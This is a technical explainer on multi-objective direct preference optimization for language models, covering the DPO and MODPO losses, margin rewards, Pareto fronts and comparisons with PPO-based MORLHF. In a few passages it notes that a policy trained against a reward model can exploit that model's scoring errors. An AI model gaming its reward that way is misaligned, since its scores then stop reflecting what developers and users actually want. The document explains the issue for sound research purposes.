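# Multi-objective direct preference optimization without reinforcement learning

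## Background on preferences, rewards and trade-offs

Multi-objective direct preference optimization is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model toward several preferences at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, without reinforcement learning. These methods train the model on recorded judgments about which of two responses is better, much as one would train an ordinary classifier. The established alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) still describes as dominant for alignment. In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score responses. The language model then generates responses, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Each additional preference requires another scoring model, and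 users who weigh the preferences differently need separately trained language models, so the amount of training multiplies.

### One prompt, two rankings

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares how three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model respond to a request for the Secretary of State's home address. Each version was trained with a different balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The version trained for helpfulness alone named the office-holder and gave a purported private address for him. The version with a weight of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness gave a public office address in Sacramento, where California's secretary of state works. The version with a weight of only 0.1 on helpfulness declined. A rater who cares only about whether the response meets the request will prefer the private address, while a rater who cares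 only about harm will prefer the refusal.

A preference pair records one such choice: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$. The objective is the dimension on which the rater judges the responses, and changing it can reverse the preference. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a dataset by having crowdworkers rank responses to provocative prompts once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, which produced more than 360,000 comparisons on each. In their example, a detailed and accurate answer to a request for a way to make methamphetamine ranks high on helpfulness and at the bottom on harmlessness. The labels are noisy, with crowdworkers agreeing with one another on 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness comparisons, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

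### From comparisons to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, is the usual way to turn noisy choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a rater preferring one response over another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

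Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means raters choose the better response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers typically take a copy of the language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fit it by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the recorded pairs.

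### The KL-regularized objective and its optimum

The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Pushing it toward high reward and nothing else tends to fail, because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from. A policy that wanders far from them can exploit errors in the scores, or collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer. RLHF therefore penalizes distance from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning on good example responses:

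$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the policy generates, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into minimizing the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)$. Now define a candidate distribution

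$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimize becomes $\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

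A toy example shows how $\beta$ affects the optimal policy. The reference model gives a dull answer with probability 0.8 and a good one with probability 0.2, and the good answer's reward is one point higher. The optimal policy then gives the good answer 65% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. (Zhou and colleagues used these two values of $\beta$ in their safety experiments.) Nobody can evaluate the formula directly for a real model because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, so RLHF approaches the optimum by trial and error.

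### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around the sum. They took the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. The probability of a recorded choice then contains nothing except the likelihoods that the two language models assign to the two responses, and those are easy to compute. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with trainable parameters $\theta$ and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

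$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The number inside $\sigma$ is the preferred response's value of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ minus the other response's. This quantity acts as an implicit reward, so the policy also serves as the reward model. A gradient step raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The $\log Z(x)$ term cancels only when two responses to the same prompt are compared. It remains when a single response is scored, which is one reason methods in this family use comparisons even when they also have numerical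 scores.

Writing rewards in this form loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and each group of such equivalent functions contains one member with $Z(x) = 1$, which is the implicit reward. However, the result assumes that raters behave as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and it describes only the optimum, so it gives little assurance about training that stops short of it. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that no theorem links a given fall in the DPO loss to a rise in expected reward.

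### Weighing several objectives

With $n$ objectives there are $n$ reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_n$. A weight vector $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ of non-negative numbers that sum to one expresses how much each counts. Linear scalarization replaces the separate rewards with their weighted sum, and the closed-form optimum carries over unchanged:

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

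Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) approximates this policy by training one reward model per objective, fixing a weight vector and running reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. Each new weighting requires another reinforcement learning run. Zhou and colleagues used six weightings for helpfulness against harmlessness, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For three objectives, they varied each weight in steps of one third, which gives ten combinations.

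Using a weighted sum assumes that a large enough gain in helpfulness can offset any amount of harm, and Zhou and colleagues concede that human preferences may not always combine linearly. The weights also apply to unnormalized rewards, so if helpfulness scores vary ten times as widely as harmlessness scores, helpfulness dominates the combined score even when the weights are equal.

### What PPO does during training

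Most MORLHF experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the reinforcement learning. *HetRL* (2025), a paper on distributing this kind of training across mixed hardware, sets out the workflow. The policy, known in PPO as the actor, first generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reference model computes the log-probability of each token in them, the reward model scores each response, and a further model called the critic estimates the return to be expected. PPO deducts the KL penalty from the score and compares the outcome with the critic's estimate. The difference is the advantage $A$, positive when a response turned out better than expected. An update then maximizes, token by token,

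$$\min\big(\rho A, \; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the actor generated it. Clipping removes any gain from moving $\rho$ beyond the band in the favored direction; Zhou and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, a band of 20% either way. The critic trains alongside the actor to predict returns more accurately, and the next iteration starts with fresh responses.

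*Efficient RLHF* (2023) says this procedure needs at least four models: an actor and a critic, which are trained, and a reward model and a reference model, which stay frozen. Adding a separate reward model for a second objective brings the total to five. *ReaL* (2024), which describes a system for speeding up RLHF, counts six model operations per iteration, and only generation needs a new pass through the network for every token. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it doesn't generate any text during training.

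Rafailov and colleagues show that $\beta \log Z(x)$, the term that DPO cancels, can serve as a baseline for how much reward a prompt offers. Without a baseline, PPO's gradient estimates can become very noisy. A learned critic can supply one, but it can be hard to train. DPO does not need a baseline because it compares two responses to the same prompt.

### Comparing trade-offs

Scores on two objectives do not always put models in order. Take four models with invented scores, where higher is better:

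| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. In the table, B dominates D, and no model dominates A, B or C, so these three form the table's Pareto front. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definition for training losses, where lower is better. The true Pareto front consists of the outcomes that no possible policy dominates, and nobody can observe it for a language model. Experiments instead plot an empirical front, which shows the best trade-offs among the models a method produced.

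Weights select points on the front. A has the highest weighted sum when the weight on helpfulness is below one third, C when it is above three fifths, and B in between. If B were missing, D would join the front, since neither A nor C dominates it, but no weighting would select it. In principle this matters little, because a policy that responded like A half the time and like C the other half would average 3 on both objectives and dominate D. But a handful of trained models doesn't include such a mixture, so weighted sums can skip models that some users would want.

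Hypervolume condenses a front into one number. *Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) defines it as the volume covered by boxes that stretch from a chosen reference point (unrelated to the reference model) up to each point in the set. With two objectives, the volume is an area. In the example, with the reference point at (0, 0), this area splits into vertical strips of 5, 8 and 2, for a total of 15. D adds nothing because its box lies inside B's. Hypervolume can be computed without knowing the true front. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) explains that it is also strictly Pareto-compliant, meaning that a set that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume.

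When neither of two solution sets dominates the other, the choice of reference point can determine which has the higher hypervolume. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example in which the first set leads 44 to 40 under one reference point and trails 48 to 49 under another. Hypervolume also does not account for which weighting produced which model, so a method could score well even if its model trained with a 0.8 weight on helpfulness behaves like one trained with 0.4. And it measures only the objectives included in the calculation. Zhou and colleagues plot KL divergence alongside the two rewards when comparing their method with MORLHF, because a slightly higher reward may not justify a much larger departure from the reference model.

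### Offline and online training

The original DPO is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of responses collected before training starts. PPO is online, because each round of updates uses responses that the current policy, or a very recent version of it, has just generated. Training can also fall between the two. Lanchantin and colleagues vary $s$, the number of training steps between updates to the model that generates responses, each of which gives it the latest parameters. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when $s = \infty$.

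Online DPO did much better than offline DPO in single-objective tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, the starting model had a win rate of 27%. Offline DPO raised it to 53% and online DPO to 83%. Updating the generator every ten steps gave 82%, and GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the critic with the average score of a group of responses, gave 75%. The gap was smaller on the Math500 mathematics test, where offline DPO solved 54% of problems and DPO with the generator updated every hundred steps solved 59%. Even the offline runs used responses from the starting model, so unfamiliar data cannot explain the shortfall. The more likely cause is that the policy changes during training, while the recorded comparisons are still between responses from the starting model.

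Earlier evidence looked better for offline training. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on summarizing forum posts, using a 6-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. That is a modest lead over one PPO baseline from 2023, and it does not show that recorded data suffice in general. Online training, however, requires someone or something to judge the new responses. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model to do this for open-ended instructions. With several objectives, every new batch would need a judgment on each one, which would bring back much of the machinery that DPO removed. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that repeated rounds of DPO on fresh responses beat a single offline pass, but take more work because responses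 must be repeatedly generated and annotated.

Optimizing several objectives without reinforcement learning therefore raises two questions. The first is which loss, given recorded comparisons and a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, has $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ as its optimum. Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), the method of Zhou and colleagues, inserts the other objectives' rewards into the loss for one of them, rather than taking the obvious option of adding up one DPO loss per objective. Users also differ in the weights they want, so the second question is how a developer can cover the whole range of weightings without training a separate model for each.

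## How MODPO adds other rewards to the preference margin

MODPO trains a policy toward a weighted sum of rewards, such as 60% helpfulness and 40% harmlessness. Ordinary DPO has no labels to fit for this sum, because raters chose the more helpful response or the more harmless one and never judged the weighted combination. Zhou and colleagues therefore pick one objective that does have preference pairs, write its reward in terms of the policy they want and the remaining rewards, and fit that expression to the pairs.

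### Deriving the loss

Call the chosen objective the main objective and give it the index $k$. Taking the logarithm of the closed-form optimum $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ expresses the weighted reward through its own optimal policy, just as DPO does with a single reward:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, r_i(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Moving the other objectives to the right-hand side and dividing by $w_k$ isolates the main reward:

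$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \sum_{i \neq k} w_i \, r_i(x,y)\right)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters who judge the main objective choose $y^+$ over $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-))$. As in DPO, the subtraction removes $\beta \log Z(x)$. What remains contains the unknown policy $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$, which a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ replaces, and the true rewards for the other objectives, which estimates $\hat r_i$ replace. To keep the result readable, write $\Delta_\theta$ for the log-ratio difference, meaning how far training has shifted the policy toward $y^+$ and away from $y^-$:

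$$\Delta_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The MODPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,\Delta_\theta \;-\; \sum_{i \neq k} \frac{w_i}{w_k}\big(\hat r_i(x,y^+) - \hat r_i(x,y^-)\big)\right)\right]$$

with the average taken over the main objective's pairs only. The other objectives enter as plain numbers attached to each pair. In Zhou and colleagues' implementation this takes two more lines of code than DPO.

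### What the scaling factor does

The factor $\beta / w_k$ corrects for the main reward being only part of the total. Suppose two responses tie on every other objective and differ by 1 on the main one. Raters choose the better response 73% of the time, whatever weight the developer chooses. At $w_k = 0.5$, the weighted sum differs by only 0.5, so the policy's implicit reward gap $\beta \Delta_\theta$ should also be 0.5. Dividing by $w_k$ restores the gap of 1 that matches the raters' choices. Without the division, training would push the implicit reward gap to 1, giving the main objective twice its intended weight.

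Without other rewards, lowering $w_k$ has the same effect as raising $\beta$ in DPO. At $\beta = 0.1$, the coefficient on $\Delta_\theta$ is 0.2 when $w_k = 0.5$ and rises to 0.5 when $w_k = 0.2$. With a larger coefficient, the policy needs to move less far from the reference model to fit the same labels.

### What the margin does

The sum subtracted inside the loss is the margin. When the preferred response is also better on the other objectives, the margin is positive, and the policy must favor that response by more before the pair counts as correctly ordered. If the preferred response is worse on them, the margin is negative, and the pair can count as correctly ordered even if the policy slightly favors the other response. The ratio $w_i / w_k$ sets how many points of the main objective $k$ offset one point of objective $i$. If helpfulness is the main objective with a weight of 0.2 and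 harmlessness has a weight of 0.8, one point of harmlessness offsets four points of helpfulness.

MODPO's margin carries information about an objective that the preference labels do not cover, whereas single-objective methods use margins to change how strongly a pair counts on the objective the raters judged. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes ODPO and SimPO, two relatives of DPO, as subtracting a target margin so that the policy must favor the preferred response by a set amount. The paper's own method, γ-PO, gives each pair its own target. The target is large where the policy's rewards for the two responses are far apart and small where they nearly tie, because the label on a near-tie is more likely to be wrong. γ-PO raised results on chat benchmarks by 4.4% on average.

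### A worked example

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, two objectives have weights of 0.5 each, and $\Delta_\theta = 2$ for a pair of responses. Training has then multiplied the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's by about 7.4, compared with the reference model. The scaled term is $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. Because the weights are equal, the margin is the difference in the other reward between the two responses.

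| Difference in the other reward | −1 | +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled log-ratio difference | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Logit (the number inside $\sigma$) | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Loss | 0.22 | 1.04 |
| Gradient weight, $\sigma(-\text{logit})$ | 0.20 | 0.65 |

In the left column, the preferred response is worse on the other objective. The policy already favors it by more than the weighted sum requires, so the loss is low and the next update is weak. In the right column, both objectives favor the same response, but the policy does not yet favor it by enough, so the update is more than three times as strong.

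### How the policy learns to disfavor a labeled winner

Suppose response A scores 0.8 higher than response B on the main reward and 1 lower on the other. The weighted sum differs by $0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times 1 = -0.1$. Dividing by $\beta$ gives an optimal log-ratio difference of −1. The optimal policy's odds of producing A rather than B are therefore 37% of the reference model's, even though most raters label A the winner.

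A loss that trains on those labels can produce this result because a minority of the labels favor B. Each update on a pair raises the likelihood of its labeled winner relative to the loser, and a negative margin weakens that push but never reverses it. With a lead of 0.8, raters choose A 69% of the time, giving a margin of −1, and B 31% of the time, giving a margin of +1. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, the gradient weights are 0.27 for an A label and 0.73 for a B label. Multiplying each weight by how often its label occurs gives a pull of 0.19 toward A and 0.23 toward B, so the policy moves toward B. The two pulls balance at $\Delta_\theta = -1$.

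Real datasets usually have only one label per pair. If that label is A, the loss on the pair keeps falling as the policy favors A more, no matter how strongly it already does. The balancing labels must come from other pairs that the network treats as similar, such as a cautious answer and a reckless one to a related prompt. With few such pairs, or with long training on the same ones, the policy can favor the labeled winner even when the other response has the higher weighted sum.

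### Training in two stages

MODPO training begins with a reward model for each objective except the main one. The developer then chooses a weight vector and trains a policy with the MODPO loss, repeating this step for every weighting of interest. The reward models stay the same throughout because the weights only multiply their outputs. The responses don't change either, so the developer could score them once and store the results.

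In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues used a subset of 10,000 examples from BeaverTails. They fitted the margin reward to harmlessness comparisons and trained the policies on helpfulness comparisons. The reference model was a reproduction of Alpaca 7B, an instruction-following model, and the same model had generated the responses in BeaverTails.

Their question-answering experiments skipped the first stage because other researchers had already released reward models trained on the dataset, QA-Feedback. It contains overall comparisons between answers as well as marks on individual errors. Zhou and colleagues used the overall comparisons as the main objective and took relevance, factuality or completeness as the margin. The relevance and factuality models give each part of a sentence −1 if it contains an error and +1 if it doesn't. A margin reward can thus be any function that scores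 a response, whether or not it was derived from comparisons.

### Implicit and explicit margin rewards

When the other objective does have comparisons, a developer can build the margin reward in two ways. An explicit margin model is an ordinary reward model. An implicit one is a language model trained with DPO on the other objective. If $\pi_h$ is a model trained on harmlessness comparisons, its implicit reward is

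$$\hat r_h(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_h(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Zhou and colleagues used the implicit form for their main safety results. Its practical advantage is that $\pi_h$ is already the policy for putting all the weight on harmlessness. The MODPO loss cannot produce that policy when helpfulness is the main objective, because it divides by the weight on helpfulness, which would be zero.

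They also tested how much it matters which form the margin reward takes and which of the two datasets supplies it. They compared three combinations on the safety task, using labels generated by existing reward models instead of human raters. None of the resulting fronts strictly dominated the others, and performance was similar. This suggests that a developer can choose whichever combination is most convenient, at least with two objectives, a 7-billion-parameter model and comparison data for both objectives. The ablation did not vary the margin model's accuracy, so it does not show how MODPO behaves when the margin is wrong.

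### Objectives without preference pairs

The derivation needs preference pairs for at least one objective. Some sets of objectives have none, for example when rules or error counts supply every score. In these cases, Zhou and colleagues sample pairs of responses from the reference model and label the winner at random.

A coin flip favors neither response, so in Bradley-Terry terms the labels follow from a reward that depends only on the prompt, and such a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Every real objective can then go into the margin, and the main objective is a dummy with a coefficient of 1:

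$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \Delta_\theta - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \big(\hat r_i(x,y^+) - \hat r_i(x,y^-)\big)\right)\right]$$

Suppose one response has a weighted reward one point above the other's. If the coin flip makes it the winner, the initial logit is −1 and the gradient weight is 0.73. If the other response wins, the logit is +1 and the weight is 0.27. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the policy moves toward the better response until $\beta \Delta_\theta = 1$, where the two gradients cancel. In effect, the loss fits the policy's implicit reward differences to the given reward differences. Zhou and colleagues note that it is related to methods that do this directly by regression. The usual training curves become uninformative, because at the optimum every logit is zero and the average loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69, the same as for random guessing.

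Zhou and colleagues applied this method to relevance, factuality and completeness together by shuffling the preferences in QA-Feedback. They noticed that a model could satisfy both factuality and completeness by copying passages from the source text, so there was little conflict between the two objectives. In a further test, they replaced completeness with the real preference labels and returned to the standard loss.

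### MODPO as DPO with a mixed reference model

With an implicit margin reward, the MODPO loss simplifies in a way that Zhou and colleagues do not spell out. The following derivation takes two objectives, with weight $w$ on the main one and $1-w$ on harmlessness, and assumes that $\pi_h$ was trained with the same $\beta$ as the policy. For a single response, the quantity that the loss compares is

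$$\frac{\beta}{w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \frac{1-w}{w}\,\beta \log \frac{\pi_h}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}
= \frac{\beta}{w}\Big(\log \pi_\theta - w \log \pi_{\text{ref}} - (1-w)\log \pi_h\Big)$$

The last two terms are the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean of the two models. Dividing that mean by its sum over all responses, $C(x)$, gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{w}\;\pi_h(y \mid x)^{1-w}}{C(x)}$$

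Like $Z(x)$, the normalizer depends only on the prompt and cancels between the two responses. The MODPO loss therefore equals

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss on the main objective's pairs, with $\beta / w$ in place of $\beta$ and the mixture in place of the reference model. With more objectives, each margin model's exponent in the mixture is its own weight, and the original model's exponent is still $w_k$.

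Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a full answer and a refusal. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the harmlessness model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At equal weights, the geometric mixture gives the full answer 40% of the time. If the full answer's helpfulness reward is 0.2 higher than the refusal's and $\beta = 0.1$, helpfulness training raises its share from 40% to 64%, whereas DPO on helpfulness alone would have raised it from 80% to 97%. Substituting the two rewards into the formula for $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ also gives 64%.

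A geometric mixture lowers the probability of a response that one of the models almost rules out much more than an average of probabilities does. If the original model gives a response a probability of 0.1 and the harmlessness model gives it one in ten million, the average is about 0.05, while the geometric mean at equal weights is 0.0001 before normalization. A harmlessness model can therefore nearly rule out a response by itself, which is useful for instructions on making a weapon but harmful when the model has wrongly learned to avoid an innocent topic. In that case, helpfulness training starts with the bias and has to overcome it.

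*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) supplies another way to read the result. The paper concerns developers who want to draw on several pretrained models at once, and it proves that a weighted sum of KL penalties toward several reference models equals one penalty toward their geometric mixture, apart from a term that does not depend on the policy. Applied to MODPO, this means that the policy solves

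$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] - \beta\,\frac{1-w}{w}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_h\big]$$

Training rewards the policy for helpfulness and penalizes it for diverging from the original model and from the harmlessness model. The two penalties are equally strong at equal weights. At a helpfulness weight of 0.2, the penalty for diverging from the harmlessness model is four times as strong as the penalty for diverging from the original.

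*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) uses the same rearrangement to seek the most helpful policy whose expected harm stays below a threshold. The method subtracts harm, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$, from the helpfulness reward. It first trains a model on helpfulness with DPO and uses that model's implicit reward as the margin. It then trains on comparisons of harm, with a factor of $1/\lambda$ where MODPO has $1/w_k$. Because the helpfulness reward stays at full strength, the original model cancels out of the loss. The second stage is therefore DPO on the harm comparisons, with the helpfulness-trained model as its reference and $\beta/\lambda$ as its coefficient.

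If the margin model was trained with a coefficient $\beta_h$ different from $\beta$, its implicit reward is $\beta_h \log(\pi_h / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the exponents in the mixture become $(1-w)\beta_h/\beta$ for the margin model and one minus that for the original reference. With $\beta_h = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and equal weights, they are 2.5 and −1.5, so the effective reference lies beyond the margin model rather than between the two models. The formula still targets the right policy, but it amplifies the margin model's idiosyncrasies.

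### When MODPO and MORLHF have the same optimum

Zhou and colleagues claim, in the version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024, that MODPO theoretically yields the same optimal solutions as MORLHF. Their proof shows that for any function $g(x,y)$, every reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - g$ for some policy $\pi$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting a margin therefore does not limit which main rewards the loss can represent. MODPO recovers the main reward exactly, and its policy is $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$, if it has unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, the network is flexible enough to represent the answer, and training reaches the minimum of the loss.

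That is a sound result about the optimum, but it rests on more than those idealizations.

**Correct margin rewards.** The proof works for any $g$, including a wrong one. If the margin models are off, the loss can still reach its minimum, and the policy it reaches satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = w_k\, r_k(x,y) + \sum_{i \neq k} w_i\, \hat r_i(x,y) + \text{a term in } x$$

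Any error in $\hat r_i$ affects the policy, multiplied by $w_i / \beta$. With a weight of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.5 in the difference in $\hat r_i$ between two responses shifts their log-ratio difference by 2.5, which changes their relative odds by a factor of about 12. The training loss can't be used to detect such errors. Zhou and colleagues report that the MODPO loss reaches similar training accuracy to the DPO loss, which is evidence that training is stable but not that the margin is correct.

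MORLHF with the same faulty reward model would optimize the same distorted sum, so the two methods still share an optimum. But in MORLHF, PPO queries the reward model on newly generated responses, so the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors. MODPO queries it only on recorded responses, which protects against this but creates a smaller problem. Because BeaverTails labels the same responses on both objectives, a margin model can score pairs it was trained on, and an overfitted model would give those pairs scores that are too extreme.

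*DDO-RM* (2026) identifies the same weakness in a related method, which uses reward scores to reshape a whole distribution over candidate responses. It warns that such a method depends more on well-calibrated scores than one that uses only the order of two responses. Similarly, DPO on harmlessness comparisons requires only a label for the safer response, whereas MODPO also requires a measure of how much safer it is. *DDO-RM* recommends stress tests with noisy, rescaled and miscalibrated rewards, which would also be useful for MODPO.

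**Comparable reward scales.** The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of the main reward in MODPO, and the developer cannot normalize it. Margin rewards fitted to comparisons have the same kind of scale, which reflects how consistently raters choose and may have little to do with how much an objective matters. Rewards from rules have whatever scale their designer chose. If two rewards have equal weights, doubling one has the same effect as raising its weight to two thirds, lowering the other's to one third, and reducing $\beta$ by a third. MODPO and MORLHF share an optimum at a given $\mathbf{w}$ only if they use rewards on the same scales. If a developer standardizes the reward models before running PPO and does not adjust the MODPO weights to match, the two methods optimize different objectives at the same $\mathbf{w}$.

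The data must have enough coverage because the loss constrains the policy only through the recorded pairs and can do little to constrain it on responses unlike them. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* formalizes coverage as a bound on the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The strict version requires the bound for every policy. A weaker version requires it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model, which suits methods that penalize this divergence.

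The ratio matters most for behavior that the reference model rarely shows. If the reference model refuses once in 10,000 responses and the optimal policy refuses once in ten, the ratio is 1,000. A dataset of 20,000 responses from the reference model would contain about two refusals, which provide almost no evidence about how much to raise the likelihood of refusing. PPO could sample more refusals as training made them more common. Du and colleagues prove bounds on how far their constrained method can fall short of its optimum, but with recorded data alone, those bounds depend on coverage. They remove this dependence in a variant that collects new comparisons and gives a bonus to unfamiliar responses, so the variant is no longer offline. Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments had an advantage because their reference model had produced the recorded responses itself.

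Even when all these conditions hold, the two methods can produce different results, because either may stop short of the shared optimum. MODPO mostly matched or beat MORLHF on the fronts that Zhou and colleagues measured. This is evidence about what each method reaches in practice, but it cannot confirm the theorem.

### Weights near zero

Dividing by $w_k$ causes problems when the main objective has a small weight. With two objectives, the margin is the other reward's difference times $(1-w_k)/w_k$. This multiplier is 1 at a main weight of 0.5, 4 at 0.2 and 99 at 0.01. At small weights, most logits start far from zero, where $\sigma$ is nearly flat, so a pair produces either almost no gradient or the largest gradient possible. That maximum, with respect to $\Delta_\theta$, is $\beta/w_k$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ grows from 0.2 to 10 as $w_k$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01. A learning rate that suits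 one weighting may therefore be far too high for another.

The loss scales errors in the margin by the same multiplier. An error of 0.1 shifts the logit by 0.4 when the main weight is 0.2 and by almost 10 when it is 0.01, which far outweighs the label's contribution. The optimum stays well behaved because the factor of $1/w_k$ cancels when solving for the policy, but it is hard to reach with a finite dataset and a fixed number of updates.

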